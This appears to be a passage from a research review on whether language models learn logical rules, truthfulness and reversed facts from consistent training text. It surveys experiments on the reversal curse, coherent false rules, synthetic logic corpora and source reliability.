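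Accuracy improved abruptly as N increased. On unfinished sentences, it rose from almost nothing at 2,000 groups to nearly 100% at 20,000. On direct questions, it improved only above 20,000 groups and reached about 85%. A harder rule, that the father of someone's father is their grandfather, needed even more examples, with accuracy near zero at 50,000 groups and 47.6% at 100,000.

The researchers saw the same jump when they started from the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had already trained on web pages. Before this training, it completed 6% of the inverse relations correctly. Its accuracy was still below 40% after training on 30,000 groups, but reached 98.9% after 50,000. The initial 6% is only slight evidence against the idea that ordinary text teaches such rules, because GPT-2 dates from 2019 and phrases like "holds the relation of son to" are rare in ordinary English.

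### A rule or a habit of copying

Very small models could also complete the sentences about new people. A three-layer model reached about 85%, as did a two-layer model once N exceeded 10,000. A one-layer model reached only about 10%. Either the rule is easy for a network to represent, or the test is easy to pass without representing the rule.

The second possibility is serious because the prompt mentions only two people, and the right answer is always the one who is not the subject of the unfinished sentence. A model that supplied the other name would get every item right without distinguishing fathers from uncles. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that shallow matching could solve some of the questions. Adding a third person to the prompt, or asking a question whose answer does not follow from the prompt, would make the test more demanding. The names of the new people are also not entirely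 new, because they recombine first, middle and last names from the training text.

Some of the rules are also not valid in English. "A is the father of B" does not entail "B is the son of A", and "A is the brother of B" does not entail "B is the brother of A", because B may be female. The program ignores gender when it assigns names, so in one of its groups Gabriel is Edward's wife. The models learned rules that held throughout their corpus, whether or not the rules were valid. The hypothesis that models learn logic as a regularity in their training text predicts this, so training on text with consistent errors would be an important further test.

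Inference from stored facts showed the opposite trend, getting worse as N grew. The 12-layer model answered over 95% of these questions correctly with 2,000 groups, but fewer than 5% with 200,000. Its memory of the facts themselves also declined. Deeper models did much better on large corpora, so Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to a lack of room for so many names rather than a failure to learn the rule.

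The high score at 2,000 groups is harder to interpret, because the same model scored about zero on new people. It may have recalled names instead of applying the rule. In the incomplete groups, if the text states that A is the father of B, then B is the only other person who appears in sentences beginning with A's name. B is also the answer to "Who is the son of A?", so the model could answer correctly by recalling the name that usually follows A's, whatever the relation. The two-layer models showed the opposite pattern, scoring about 85% on new people and almost zero on stored facts, so success on either test is poor evidence of success on the other.

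Zhu and colleagues also examined the order of the names in a question and its answer. Suppose the text states "A is the father of B". A forward question gives A and asks for B, following the order in the text, while a reverse question gives B and asks for A. "Who is the son of A?" is therefore a forward question, although it requires an inference, and "Who is the father of B?" is a reverse question, although it asks for the fact stated in the text.

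The models did far better on forward questions than on reverse ones, both for facts in the text and for inferences. Within each order, they did about equally well on inverse and symmetric relations. If they had done worse on reverse questions because they didn't know how "father" relates to "son", they should have done better on reverse questions about friends, since "friend" is the right word in both directions. The training text gave jobs in both orders ("chef is the job of A" and "A works as a chef"), and for jobs the difference between forward and reverse questions almost disappeared.

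The researchers also trained a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides instead of writing from left to right. It did slightly better on reverse questions than on forward ones. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse comes mainly from left-to-right prediction, which is one of several explanations. Their result also undermines the storage argument's assumption that a model can store n facts and look each one up from either end.

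### Consistency without a demonstration

Every complete group in this experiment states its relations in both directions within the same paragraph. With N = 10,000 and K = 10, the model trains on 100,000 such paragraphs, where a sentence about a husband, for example, appears near the matching sentence about his wife. The 500 test groups lack one direction, so about 95% of all the groups show both. Ordinary writers seldom state the same relation twice in a paragraph. The experiment therefore shows that small models can generalise from a rule that the text demonstrates thousands of times, but not that they could infer the rule from scattered documents that merely agree with one another.

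Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, tested something closer to that. They trained models on two copies of English that had the same grammar and vocabulary but used separate sets of tokens. A model receives tokens as numbers and does not see how they are spelled, so nothing tells it that "bicycle" in one copy is the same word as "bicycle" in the other. If the vocabulary has V tokens, the connection is as simple as a rule can be:

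token in copy 2 = token in copy 1 + V

The researchers added 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and paraphrased each one many ways. They varied how often each fact appeared in each copy of English. Then they measured how much training on a fact in one copy helped the model answer questions about it in the other, as a percentage of the benefit of training on it in the same copy as the questions.

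The result was −2.6% for a model with 360 million parameters and −1.5% for one with 7 billion. Values slightly below zero reflect noise. In another run, the two copies contained the same documents apart from the invented facts, and the result was −0.1%. The two bodies of text agreed completely, and a trivial rule would have let the models use one store of facts for both, but the models did not learn that rule. For English and Arabic, the result was 0.9%.

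This is strong evidence against the general claim that training finds the simplest way to predict consistent text. The model had developed similar internal structures for the two sets of tokens, but the matching words were not aligned. The figure rose to 82.7% when the researchers forced each pair of matching tokens to share half of their internal representation, but was only 8.6% when each pair shared a fifth.

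Ordinary rephrasings are an easier case. "Ana is Ben's mother" and "Ben is Ana's child" contain the same two names, which a model can use to connect them. The two copies of English had no such overlap. Agreement between texts is therefore not enough for a model to learn how they are related, and in practice it may need shared words as well.

### Teaching logic directly

Other researchers have trained models on logical arguments. Morishita, Morio and colleagues introduced a corpus called FLD×2 in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (2024). A program writes the corpus's deductions in English, with up to eight steps each. It fills the arguments with arbitrary content, so the model has to rely on their form. It uses about 50 rules and dozens of wordings for each logical formula. It also adds misleading premises from which a conclusion almost follows.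 For example, suppose that it is raining, and that the streets flood if it rains while the drains are blocked. We can't conclude that the streets flood unless we also know that the drains are blocked.

The researchers trained two Llama 3.1 models on 100,000 of these deductions and tested them on existing benchmarks. The average score on logic benchmarks rose from 42.8 to 52.2 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 57.4 to 66.1 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model had originally been trained on over 15 trillion tokens, but it still failed a problem that gave the premises that Jessica is a cat and that cats are afraid of sheep, among several similar sentences. It did not conclude that Jessica is afraid of sheep. After the logic training, it answered correctly.

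To find out which features of the corpus mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and retrained the smaller model.

| Version of FLD×2 | Average on logic benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Complete | 52.2 |
| One wording for each formula | 52.2 |
| A vocabulary of 100 words instead of about 100,000 | 52.2 |
| Deductions of only one step | 51.5 |
| Two rules instead of about 50 | 50.4 |
| No misleading premises | 49.9 |

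Morishita and colleagues conclude that every feature is necessary, because removing any of them lowered the average over all 31 benchmarks. On the logic benchmarks, however, varied wording made no difference. Llama had presumably already learned that "if F, then G" and "F leads to G" can mean the same thing. Leaving out the misleading premises, which teach a model when a conclusion does not follow, caused the largest drop. Even consistent text can contain few such examples, since authors usually have no reason to mention conclusions they did not draw.

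In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model on formal logic before ordinary text. Their logic corpus contains derivations written in letters and logical symbols, with no English words. The derivations use 247 rule schemata, or patterns of valid inference: 49 from propositional logic, 77 from the logic of syllogisms and 121 from first-order logic, which deals with statements about all or some objects. The model had to predict the next step of a derivation from the premises, the steps so far and the conclusion to reach. After about 2.6 billion tokens of this training, the researchers replaced the parts of the model that handle individual symbols and trained it on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages.

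The finished model has 254 million parameters. It averaged 87.4% on 17 elementary tasks, compared with 77.3% for a model trained only on the web pages. Models that began with nested brackets or sorting exercises scored 80.3% and 76.8%, respectively, so starting with logic helped more than starting with these other orderly sequences of symbols.

Most of the tasks are linguistic, such as changing capitals to lowercase, forming plurals or deciding whom a pronoun refers to, so these scores do not measure deduction. Two tasks, with only six test items each, involve checking a claim against a short text, for example whether Joel arrived before Mina if Ravi arrived after Mina but before Joel. Cheng and colleagues did not test reasoning in ordinary language, and they trained only one model of each kind on the full 100 billion tokens. Their result suggests that practice with derivations helps a network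 keep track of which symbols belong together, which is useful for both language and logic.

The experiment also illustrates that training loss is a poor measure of what a model has learned. Starting with derivations and starting with brackets each reduced the loss on new web text by about 0.014 bits per token, but the model that started with brackets scored 7.1 percentage points lower on the tasks.

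### Separating rephrasing, demonstration and scale

Rephrasing mainly makes stored facts easier to find and use, but Allen-Zhu and Li found another way to do this. They used only one wording of each person's biography and mixed questions and answers about half of the people into the original training text, instead of adding them later. The model then answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. Seeing how biographies and answers correspond for some people helped almost as much as seeing five versions of everyone's biography.

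The evidence that models learn rules of inference comes mostly from text that demonstrates those rules. Zhu and colleagues' paragraphs state both directions of a relation, and FLD×2 includes every step of a deduction. Varied wording greatly improved the results with Zhu and colleagues' paragraphs but had no effect on the logic scores with FLD×2. This is probably because the small models had to learn from scratch what the four sentence formats had in common, whereas Llama already understood English. Gaber and colleagues' models learned no connection without a demonstration or shared tokens.

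The number of different facts largely determined whether Zhu and colleagues' models learned to complete sentences about new people. When there were too few facts, even a hundred versions of them did not help. Model size mattered little for that test, but it mattered for storing the facts. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, explanations helped a model with 1 billion parameters very little, but their advantage grew from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters.

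None of these experiments presents the two directions of a family relation only in separate documents, as ordinary text mostly does. Zhu and colleagues' program could generate such a corpus by printing the two directions in separate paragraphs.

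## Training experiments: text that contradicts itself

The invented biographies and families are internally consistent, but real text, even Wikipedia, sometimes contradicts itself. If a model trained on both right and wrong answers comes to favor the right ones, it may favor truth itself, or it may only be better at predicting consistent text. Experimenters cannot tell which from ordinary text, because true statements describe a single world and are therefore consistent with each other. They can separate the two explanations by writing falsehoods that are as consistent as the truth.

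### Counting every wrong answer

Krestnikov trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appears twice in the text, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. For example, the correct solution to 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x expands the brackets to 6x + 15, then subtracts 4x to get 2x + 15.

In one version of the corpus, a program put a random error into each wrong solution, such as a final answer of 2x + 11. In another version, all the wrong solutions to a type of problem followed a coherent false rule, meaning a wrong rule applied the same way throughout a corpus. One such rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, which multiplies only the first term in the brackets and gives 2x + 5 in the example.

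The usual test checks whether a model gives the right solution a higher probability than the wrong one. The result can be misleading. Suppose a model has learned only that half of the solutions are right and that a wrong solution can take any of N forms. It gives the right solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.5/N. With 12 forms, the average in the main corpus, each wrong solution gets about 0.04. The right solution is more probable in every comparison, although the model gives right and wrong solutions the same total probability.

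Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the program could have written:

share = P(right) / (P(right) + Σ P(wrongᵢ))

A model that only copies the frequencies in its training text scores exactly 50%, whatever N is. The table compares this share with pair accuracy, how often the right solution beats the one wrong solution in the text.

| Parameters | Pair accuracy, random errors | Share of the right solution, random errors | Share of the right solution, coherent false rule |
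|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Pair accuracy suggests a strong preference for right solutions at every size. The share shows a modest preference at 86 million parameters and none below that. Small models also give some probability to wrong solutions that never occurred in their training text, so their low scores do not mean that they prefer errors and could hide a slight preference for right solutions. In a related test with no false rule in the text, the right answer's share was 99.7% for the largest model but only 64.1% for the smallest.

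The size at which the preference appears also depends on the corpus. With a second corpus, which gives each problem either a right or a wrong solution but not both, the share was already 57.6% at 12 million parameters and rose to 59.4% at 86 million, close to the result from the main corpus. The preference also held when errors outnumbered right solutions. With four random errors for every right solution, a model that only copied frequencies would have a share of 20%, but the 86-million-parameter model had 36.1%.

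### Errors that follow a rule

Models of every size showed no preference for the truth over the main coherent false rules. Their scores were slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions are a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to be more probable. When the two solutions were equally long, the models preferred the correct one in 46.7% to 49.3% of pairs. Frequency had a much larger effect. When 60% of the training solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80%, it did so in 90%. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because a single false rule produces only one wrong solution to each problem.

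The same happened with ordinary prose. Krestnikov replaced names in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mixture of original and altered paragraphs preferred the original in only 46% to 49% of new pairs.

These results limit what the argument from consistent text can establish. A model can learn a system of rules from consistent text even if the rules are false. If a corpus uses a(b + c) = ab + c as often as the correct rule, learning to predict the text does not evidently favour the correct one.

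A coherent false rule can also be logically inconsistent. By the rule above, 3 × (2 + 5) is 11 and 3 × (5 + 2) is 17, even though 2 + 5 equals 5 + 2. Someone who worked out these consequences would have to give up either the rule or the rest of arithmetic. A model that only has to predict the solutions in the corpus does not need to work them out, so it can learn a false rule as easily as a true one.

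Text that makes such conflicts explicit might help. When Krestnikov built checks from other domains into the problems, pair accuracy against coherent errors rose from 47.2% to 70.9% in the smallest model and from 51.4% to 60.5% in the largest. However, the share was not measured for this version, so some or all of the improvement could come from errors taking more forms.

Models did favour the truth over one coherent false rule, which adds a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a problem and leaves the remaining steps correct. Against this rule, the correct solution had a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

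### The compression account and its failed tests

The idea that a learner compresses its data motivated these experiments. Storing either the correct method or a coherent false rule takes a fixed amount of space, however many problems there are, while random errors need a separate entry for each problem. Correct solutions should therefore beat random errors and tie with a coherent false rule, which is roughly what happened at 86 million parameters.

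The account also predicts that models will favour the truth more strongly as the false system becomes more complicated. Krestnikov tested this prediction in two ways, and it failed both times.

One test used several false rules and chose one at random for each problem. Pair accuracy rose from 47% with one rule to 79% with two and 90% with ten. This was the main evidence for compression in the first version of the paper. But more rules also mean more forms of error. The right solution's share was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten, so the apparent improvement came from how pair accuracy works. Krestnikov has withdrawn the result, though readers may still find it in summaries.

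The other test used a single false rule of adjustable length. Instead of a × b, the rule gives

a × b + T[a mod L]

where T is a table of L numbers and the remainder after dividing a by L determines which of them to add. A longer table takes more space to store. At 86 million parameters, the share was 51.9% with 4 entries, 52.6% with 16 and 51.3% with 64. It did not rise with the length of the rule. (With one entry, this is the rule that lost to the truth.)

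A further experiment suggests that predictability matters more than length. Krestnikov again produced the wrong answer by adding a number from a table. This time the table always had ten entries, but Krestnikov varied how hard it was to work out which entry the text would use. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the entry. The results table is for a model with 474 million parameters, tested on problems that were not in its training text.

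| How the text chooses its wrong answer | Share of the right answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By a calculation with all the numbers, which the model never learned | 54.8% |
| By the last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| By the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.4% |

In the first two versions, the wrong answers could also come from a wider range than the ten-entry table. The contrast between random errors and the easiest version persisted in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters.

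A share of 43.4% may not show a preference for falsehood, because much of the remaining probability was on wrong answers that the rule would not have selected. When Krestnikov compared the right answer only with the wrong answer that the rule selects, the right answer had 65.1% of the probability. The model may have moved toward the false rule, or it may have become less certain of its arithmetic. Compression remains a possible explanation, since an error that the model can predict also takes less space to store, but the experiments do not measure how much space it takes.

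### Reliable and unreliable documents

Nothing in Krestnikov's problems indicates whether a right or a wrong solution will follow, but real documents often contain such clues. If a page claims that the moon landing was a hoax, its next claim is more likely than usual to be false too. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, had already suggested that models might learn to distinguish sources in this way.

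The underlying assumption is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. To check it, they used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled about 71,000 mentions of events as certainly true or certainly false. Of these mentions, 2.09% were certainly false. If the false mentions were scattered at random, the probability that two mentions from the same article were both false would be 0.00044. The measured probability was 0.0009, about twice as high. The proportion of false mentions also varied 23% more between articles than expected by chance.

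This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a strike did not take place therefore counts as a false event. The figures show that events reported as not having happened cluster in articles, but they don't show that mistakes or lies do.

The main experiment uses artificial text in which the hypothesis holds by design. Each example has the form x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are their attributes. A true example might be "the capital of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, a program picks both at random. A model can therefore use the first attribute to predict whether the second is correct.

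Ravfogel and colleagues calculate how much this information is worth to a model that has memorised all the correct attributes. If there are very many possible attributes, it reduces the loss on the second attribute by

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

which is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the example is true. The saving is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5, where half of the examples are false, and about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99.

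Suppose there are 512 possible attributes, as in the main experiment, and ρ = 0.99. A model that recognises false examples has a loss of 0 bits on the second attribute in a true example and 9 bits in a false one, since log₂ 512 = 9. Its average loss is 0.01 × 9 = 0.09 bits. A model that ignores the first attribute has to allow for an error every time, and its average loss is about 0.17 bits. Even with only one false example in a hundred, recognising it nearly halves the average loss on this prediction.

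The model took much longer to learn from this small gain than to learn the facts. With ρ = 0.99, a one-layer model memorised the correct attributes within 1,000 batches of 128 examples. At that point it still predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty after a false first one. It began to lower that probability only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, a probe could first distinguish true from false examples using the model's internal activity. This is one possible origin of the truth directions that researchers have found in large models.

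The model appears to detect falsehood by comparing the attribute in the text with the one it has memorised. If they match, their internal representations largely cancel out. The next stage of computation rescales what is left, which makes the model more confident in its next memorised answer. If they differ, less cancels out and the prediction stays more uncertain.

Raising ρ to 0.999 delayed this development but did not prevent it. At ρ = 1, where there were no false examples, it did not happen in the fully trained model. False statements can therefore be useful in training, because learning to recognise them does not help a model whose training data contains none.

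In this experiment, "true" means only that an attribute is the usual one for its subject in the training text. If most of the examples named Lyon as the capital of France, the same mechanism would treat Paris as the error. The artificial text also has no logical structure beyond the link between the two attributes. Ravfogel and colleagues mention that it lacks inferences such as concluding that A is in C because A is in B and B is in C. The model learns whether to rely on its memory, but it does not have to derive one fact from another.

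Some evidence suggests that pretrained models also track reliability. Ravfogel and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B to complete statements about which language someone speaks. After two false statements, the model gave the correct language a probability 4.55 times lower than after two true ones. If errors tend to appear together in text, a model that predicts text well should do this, so lower loss can make a model's answers less accurate.

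### Choosing between sources when neither is right

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) wrote conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people and trained Llama 2 7B on them. Neither version of a biography could be true, so any preference had to come from something other than truth. When a newspaper-style biography disagreed with one in the style of a novel, the model favoured the newspaper version for 63.9% of the details. It also favoured correctly spelled biographies over misspelled ones 59.5% of the time.

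One explanation is that newspapers usually agree with the rest of a model's training text and novels often don't. To test it, Li and colleagues attributed conflicting biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some of the people, they added biographies without a named source, which agreed with one group nine times as often as with the other. They then tested the model on other people, who had one biography from each group and no unsourced ones. The model favoured the group that the unsourced biographies had usually agreed with. When those biographies had agreed with both groups equally often, the model favoured neither.

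The researchers also removed the preference for newspaper style by giving newspapers and novels equal support, and reversed it by supporting the novels nine to one. The model had learned that a source which agrees with the majority on some subjects is a good guide to what the text will contain on others. This habit is useful when the majority is right. The researchers further trained an existing model on artificial text, so the experiment does not establish that the original preference for newspapers arose in the same way.

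### Larger models and more realistic falsehoods

The experiments by Krestnikov and by Ravfogel and colleagues use small models or artificial text. Tests on larger models usually start with a model that has already learned a great deal and then add false statements.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on true and false versions of 52 familiar facts. Each fact had one fixed false version, such as that the capital of France is Marseille, which the text expressed in many styles. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer in 5% to 9% of cases. At 50% they did so in 27% to 33% of cases, and at 90% or more in over 55%. Because the models' original training had included the correct facts many times, the result at 50% is not evidence that they prefer truth. The overall increase does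 fit Krestnikov's finding that models adopt a predictable falsehood more often as it becomes more frequent.

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary pretraining, with nothing false added on purpose. They tested copies of the open OLMo 3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, saved at different points in training. The prompt contained correctly labeled claims that were obviously true or obviously false. The model then had to judge common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury is longer than its year.

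Performance repeatedly rose and fell during training, while results on common benchmarks remained stable. If models steadily learned to recognise truth from mostly true text, performance should have improved throughout. Wen and colleagues suggest that general mechanisms compete with shallow ones for a model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training text can determine which dominates. Larger models relied on shallow patterns less often, but still did so on harder tasks.

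*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct large-scale test of coherent falsehood. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 24 false claims, usually one at a time. For each claim, another model wrote a detailed description of a world in which the claim was true, then 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

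One false claim was that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of the usual 350 °F. The trained model used the false temperature in code for a smart oven, and the claim also affected its estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. For most of the claims, the model still repeated the falsehood when another model spent four turns pointing out the contradictions it caused. A large model can therefore learn a coherent falsehood and draw conclusions from it.

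Falsehoods that conflict with basic knowledge were less stable. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law, the model used the false law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. Earlier training apparently limited the effect of even 40,000 consistent documents. This may be because the false law conflicts with so much else in physics, which would support the idea that models tend to learn claims that fit together. But the original training text also states the correct law very often, so frequency alone could explain the result. A test to separate these explanations would need false claims that contradict equally common facts but differ in how much else they contradict.

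A model can also adopt a false statement without using it consistently. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) compares models whose training texts differ only in whether certain statements name a country's true capital or a false one. A model can favour the false capital in every direct question but act on it in only a minority of its decisions in a game. Other models answered correctly but still decided wrongly, and the gap between answers and decisions remained even after training on the true facts. The broader effects that Slocum and colleagues observed depended heavily on the variety of their documents, which described the consequences of each false claim as well as the claim itself.

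## Inferences that models fail to draw from stored facts

A model trained on a false statement about a capital may repeat it in every direct answer but rarely apply it elsewhere, so training on a statement does not guarantee that the model will infer its consequences. Models also fail to draw far simpler inferences from true statements. Anyone who knows that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was, but a language model often can't if its training text always put her name first. This failure, called the reversal curse, is the main evidence against the strong form of the argument from consistent text, according to which a model that has learned how statements are connected needs to store each fact only once.

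### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, had GPT-4 invent celebrities, each with a unique description, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these facts, training the finished model further on a small amount of new text. For 30 celebrities the name always came first, and for another 30 the description always came first. A third group of 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to show that such statements can be reversed. Each fact had 30 paraphrases, which kept the order of the original. The table shows the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on new questions about the first two groups.

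| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50% is low partly because a long description is harder to match exactly than a name. Strict marking does not explain the zeros, however. The researchers also compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training text, and found no significant difference in any of twelve training runs, three for each of four sizes of GPT-3. After training on 30 paraphrases of the sentence about Daphne Barrington, the models given the title of her film were no more likely to produce her name than anyone else's. More facts, more paraphrases and a question-and-answer format did not help either.

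The same models easily reversed a fact when it was in the prompt. After three worked examples, even the 350-million-parameter version of GPT-3 reversed nearly every statement correctly.

The curse also seems to affect facts about real people. Researchers asked GPT-4 to name the parents of famous actors and other celebrities, and it named 1,573, about 79% of those requested. Given each parent's name and ten attempts to name a child, it named the celebrity in only 33% of cases. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. GPT-4's developers may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals, but Llama 1 base models, which had no such training, showed the same gap. A likely reason is that many pages about Tom Cruise mention his mother, while few start with her.

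More text does not necessarily solve this. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that a few facts account for most mentions in any corpus, so many facts appear in only one order even in trillions of tokens. They address this by training on every text twice, the second time with the words in reverse order but the names intact.

GPT-3's failure to infer reversed facts is a problem for the hypothesis that models learn logic as a regularity in text, because the text does contain this regularity. A page that calls Tereshkova the first woman in space may well continue with "As the first woman in space, Tereshkova later…". A model would therefore predict text better if it raised the probability of the reversed sentence whenever it trained on the original. GPT-3 had seen many such pairs in its original training and did not do this.

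### The same facts in a prompt

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same text either as a long prompt or as fine-tuning data. In one test, the model had to match a description of one of Berglund's celebrities with the right name out of four. It was almost always right when the training sentences were in the prompt but almost always wrong after fine-tuning, although guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The fine-tuned model favored names that had come at the end of training sentences, whatever the question, apparently because it had learned which names tend to be answers.

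The contrast was weaker in a richer set of facts. Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with invented ones and described them in 2,200 short articles. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. If the text states that birds include eagles, the model may accept that eagles are a type of bird because another article mentions that eagles have wings. The result is relevant to ordinary text, which is also full of related facts, though they suspect that the model makes these reversals by association rather than logic. Some questions remained hard even with the articles in the prompt, especially those about categories for which the text gave only the parent category.

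Models also have to learn to reverse a fact given in the prompt. In *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025), small GPT-2-type models could read a sentence like "The son of Michael is John" and still prefer the wrong name when completing a sentence that stated the relation in reverse. Larger models reverse such facts easily, so text prediction does seem to teach them this inference, but it doesn't teach them to apply it to facts they have stored.

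### Why one direction does not teach the other

A model trained left to right on "A is B" is trained to predict B from a context that contains A. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that the reverse question requires predicting A from B, which training on that sentence does not directly reinforce.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a simplified one-layer model. The model is in effect a table of how strongly each name in the prompt supports each name as the answer. A table for a single couple illustrates the idea, with a 1 wherever the training text supports a connection.

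| | "Alice" in the prompt | "Bob" in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Alice as the answer | 0 | x |
| Bob as the answer | 1 | 0 |

"Alice's husband is Bob" accounts for the 1. The answer to "Who is Bob's wife?" depends on x, and the sentence leaves x open. Among the tables that fit the text, training tends towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of complexity that is usually lower when the rows resemble each other. For this table

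norm = 1 + |x|

so the simplest choice is x = 0. With many couples, the model gives every possible wife the same score, much as GPT-3 gave the right celebrity no advantage over a random one.

This result complicates the argument from consistent text, which assumes that training favours simpler predictors. Training does favour them in this model, but the simplest predictor of facts stated in one direction leaves out the reverse direction.

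Ma and colleagues' remedy changes which table is the simplest. They add sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", which replace both zeros in the table with ones. For x between 0 and 1, the norm is now

norm = √(4 + (1 − x)²)

which is smallest at x = 1. The model acquires the reverse fact although no sentence states it. The proof does assume that the model already represents "husband" and "wife" as opposites, so it concerns a model that has learned what the words mean and only lacks the fact.

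The remedy was less successful in a real language model. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters on 100 invented couples. Its accuracy on reverse questions stayed at zero after training on the original facts alone, and adding the sentences about Alice's name did not help. Adding more elaborate sentences, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", raised accuracy to about 50%. Accuracy was nearly 100% when each name was a single token, such as "34", but only about 10% for names of three tokens, such as "Catalina". Ma and colleagues correctly describe the added sentences as containing no new information about the couples, but each one does show that "wife" is the inverse of "husband", which "Alice is Alice" does not.

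### Two entries for one fact

Another remedy is to hide words during training and have the model predict them from the text on both sides. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained this way, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines what this kind of training changes. Its simplest test uses an artificial language with 1,000 names and 20 relations, each of which has an inverse. The training text states 99% of the facts in both directions and the other 200 in only one. It is hard to imagine a corpus that would reward learning 20 short rules more clearly, yet ordinary next-token training left accuracy on the missing directions near zero. Two training methods that hide words raised it to 100% and 99.5%. On Berglund's celebrities, the same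 methods reached 86.4% and 45.0%, with a different model for each method.

The researchers then repeated the training but never hid the name that the reverse question would ask for. Accuracy fell to 0% on all three sets of facts. The model evidently has to practise predicting A from B for each fact. It does generalize from this practice to a different form, since it practises by filling a gap at the start of "A > B" and is then asked to complete "B <", which it has never seen with these names.

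Even the successful models appear to store the two directions separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the models' internal activity just before answering a question and its reverse, and found the two far apart. They also trained a probe to recognise the step from a fact to its reverse. With one method, the probe could not distinguish this step from the step to an unrelated fact. With the other, it mostly confused the reverse with other facts about the same name. The probe can only detect linear connections, so a more complicated one may exist. If it doesn't, these models need two entries for each fact, which learning the inverse rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

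### The order of the names

These failures seem to contradict Zhu and colleagues, whose models were right over 95% of the time about directions that the training text left out. But their questions kept the names in the trained order, while Berglund's test always reversed it. Suppose the text says only that Omar is the father of Felix. To answer "Who is the son of Omar?", a model has to infer that Felix is Omar's son, but it still goes from Omar to Felix, as in the text. "Who is the father of Felix?" requires no inference, only recalling the stated fact with the names reversed. In the setting where Zhu and colleagues measured over 95% on questions like the first, accuracy on questions like the second peaked at about 50%. A model can therefore learn that fathers have sons and still be unable to recall who someone's father is when the text named the father first.

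### Combining facts from different documents

Turning a fact around takes only one premise. Many inferences take two, and the premises may come from documents that never mention each other.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One document might say that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German, and another that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. The models saw no examples of Pangolin's replies. The researchers then asked them how Pangolin would answer a question about the weather or, in a harder version, how Latent AI's chatbot would answer it. The correct reply was in German, and the models had to produce it without first writing out the facts.

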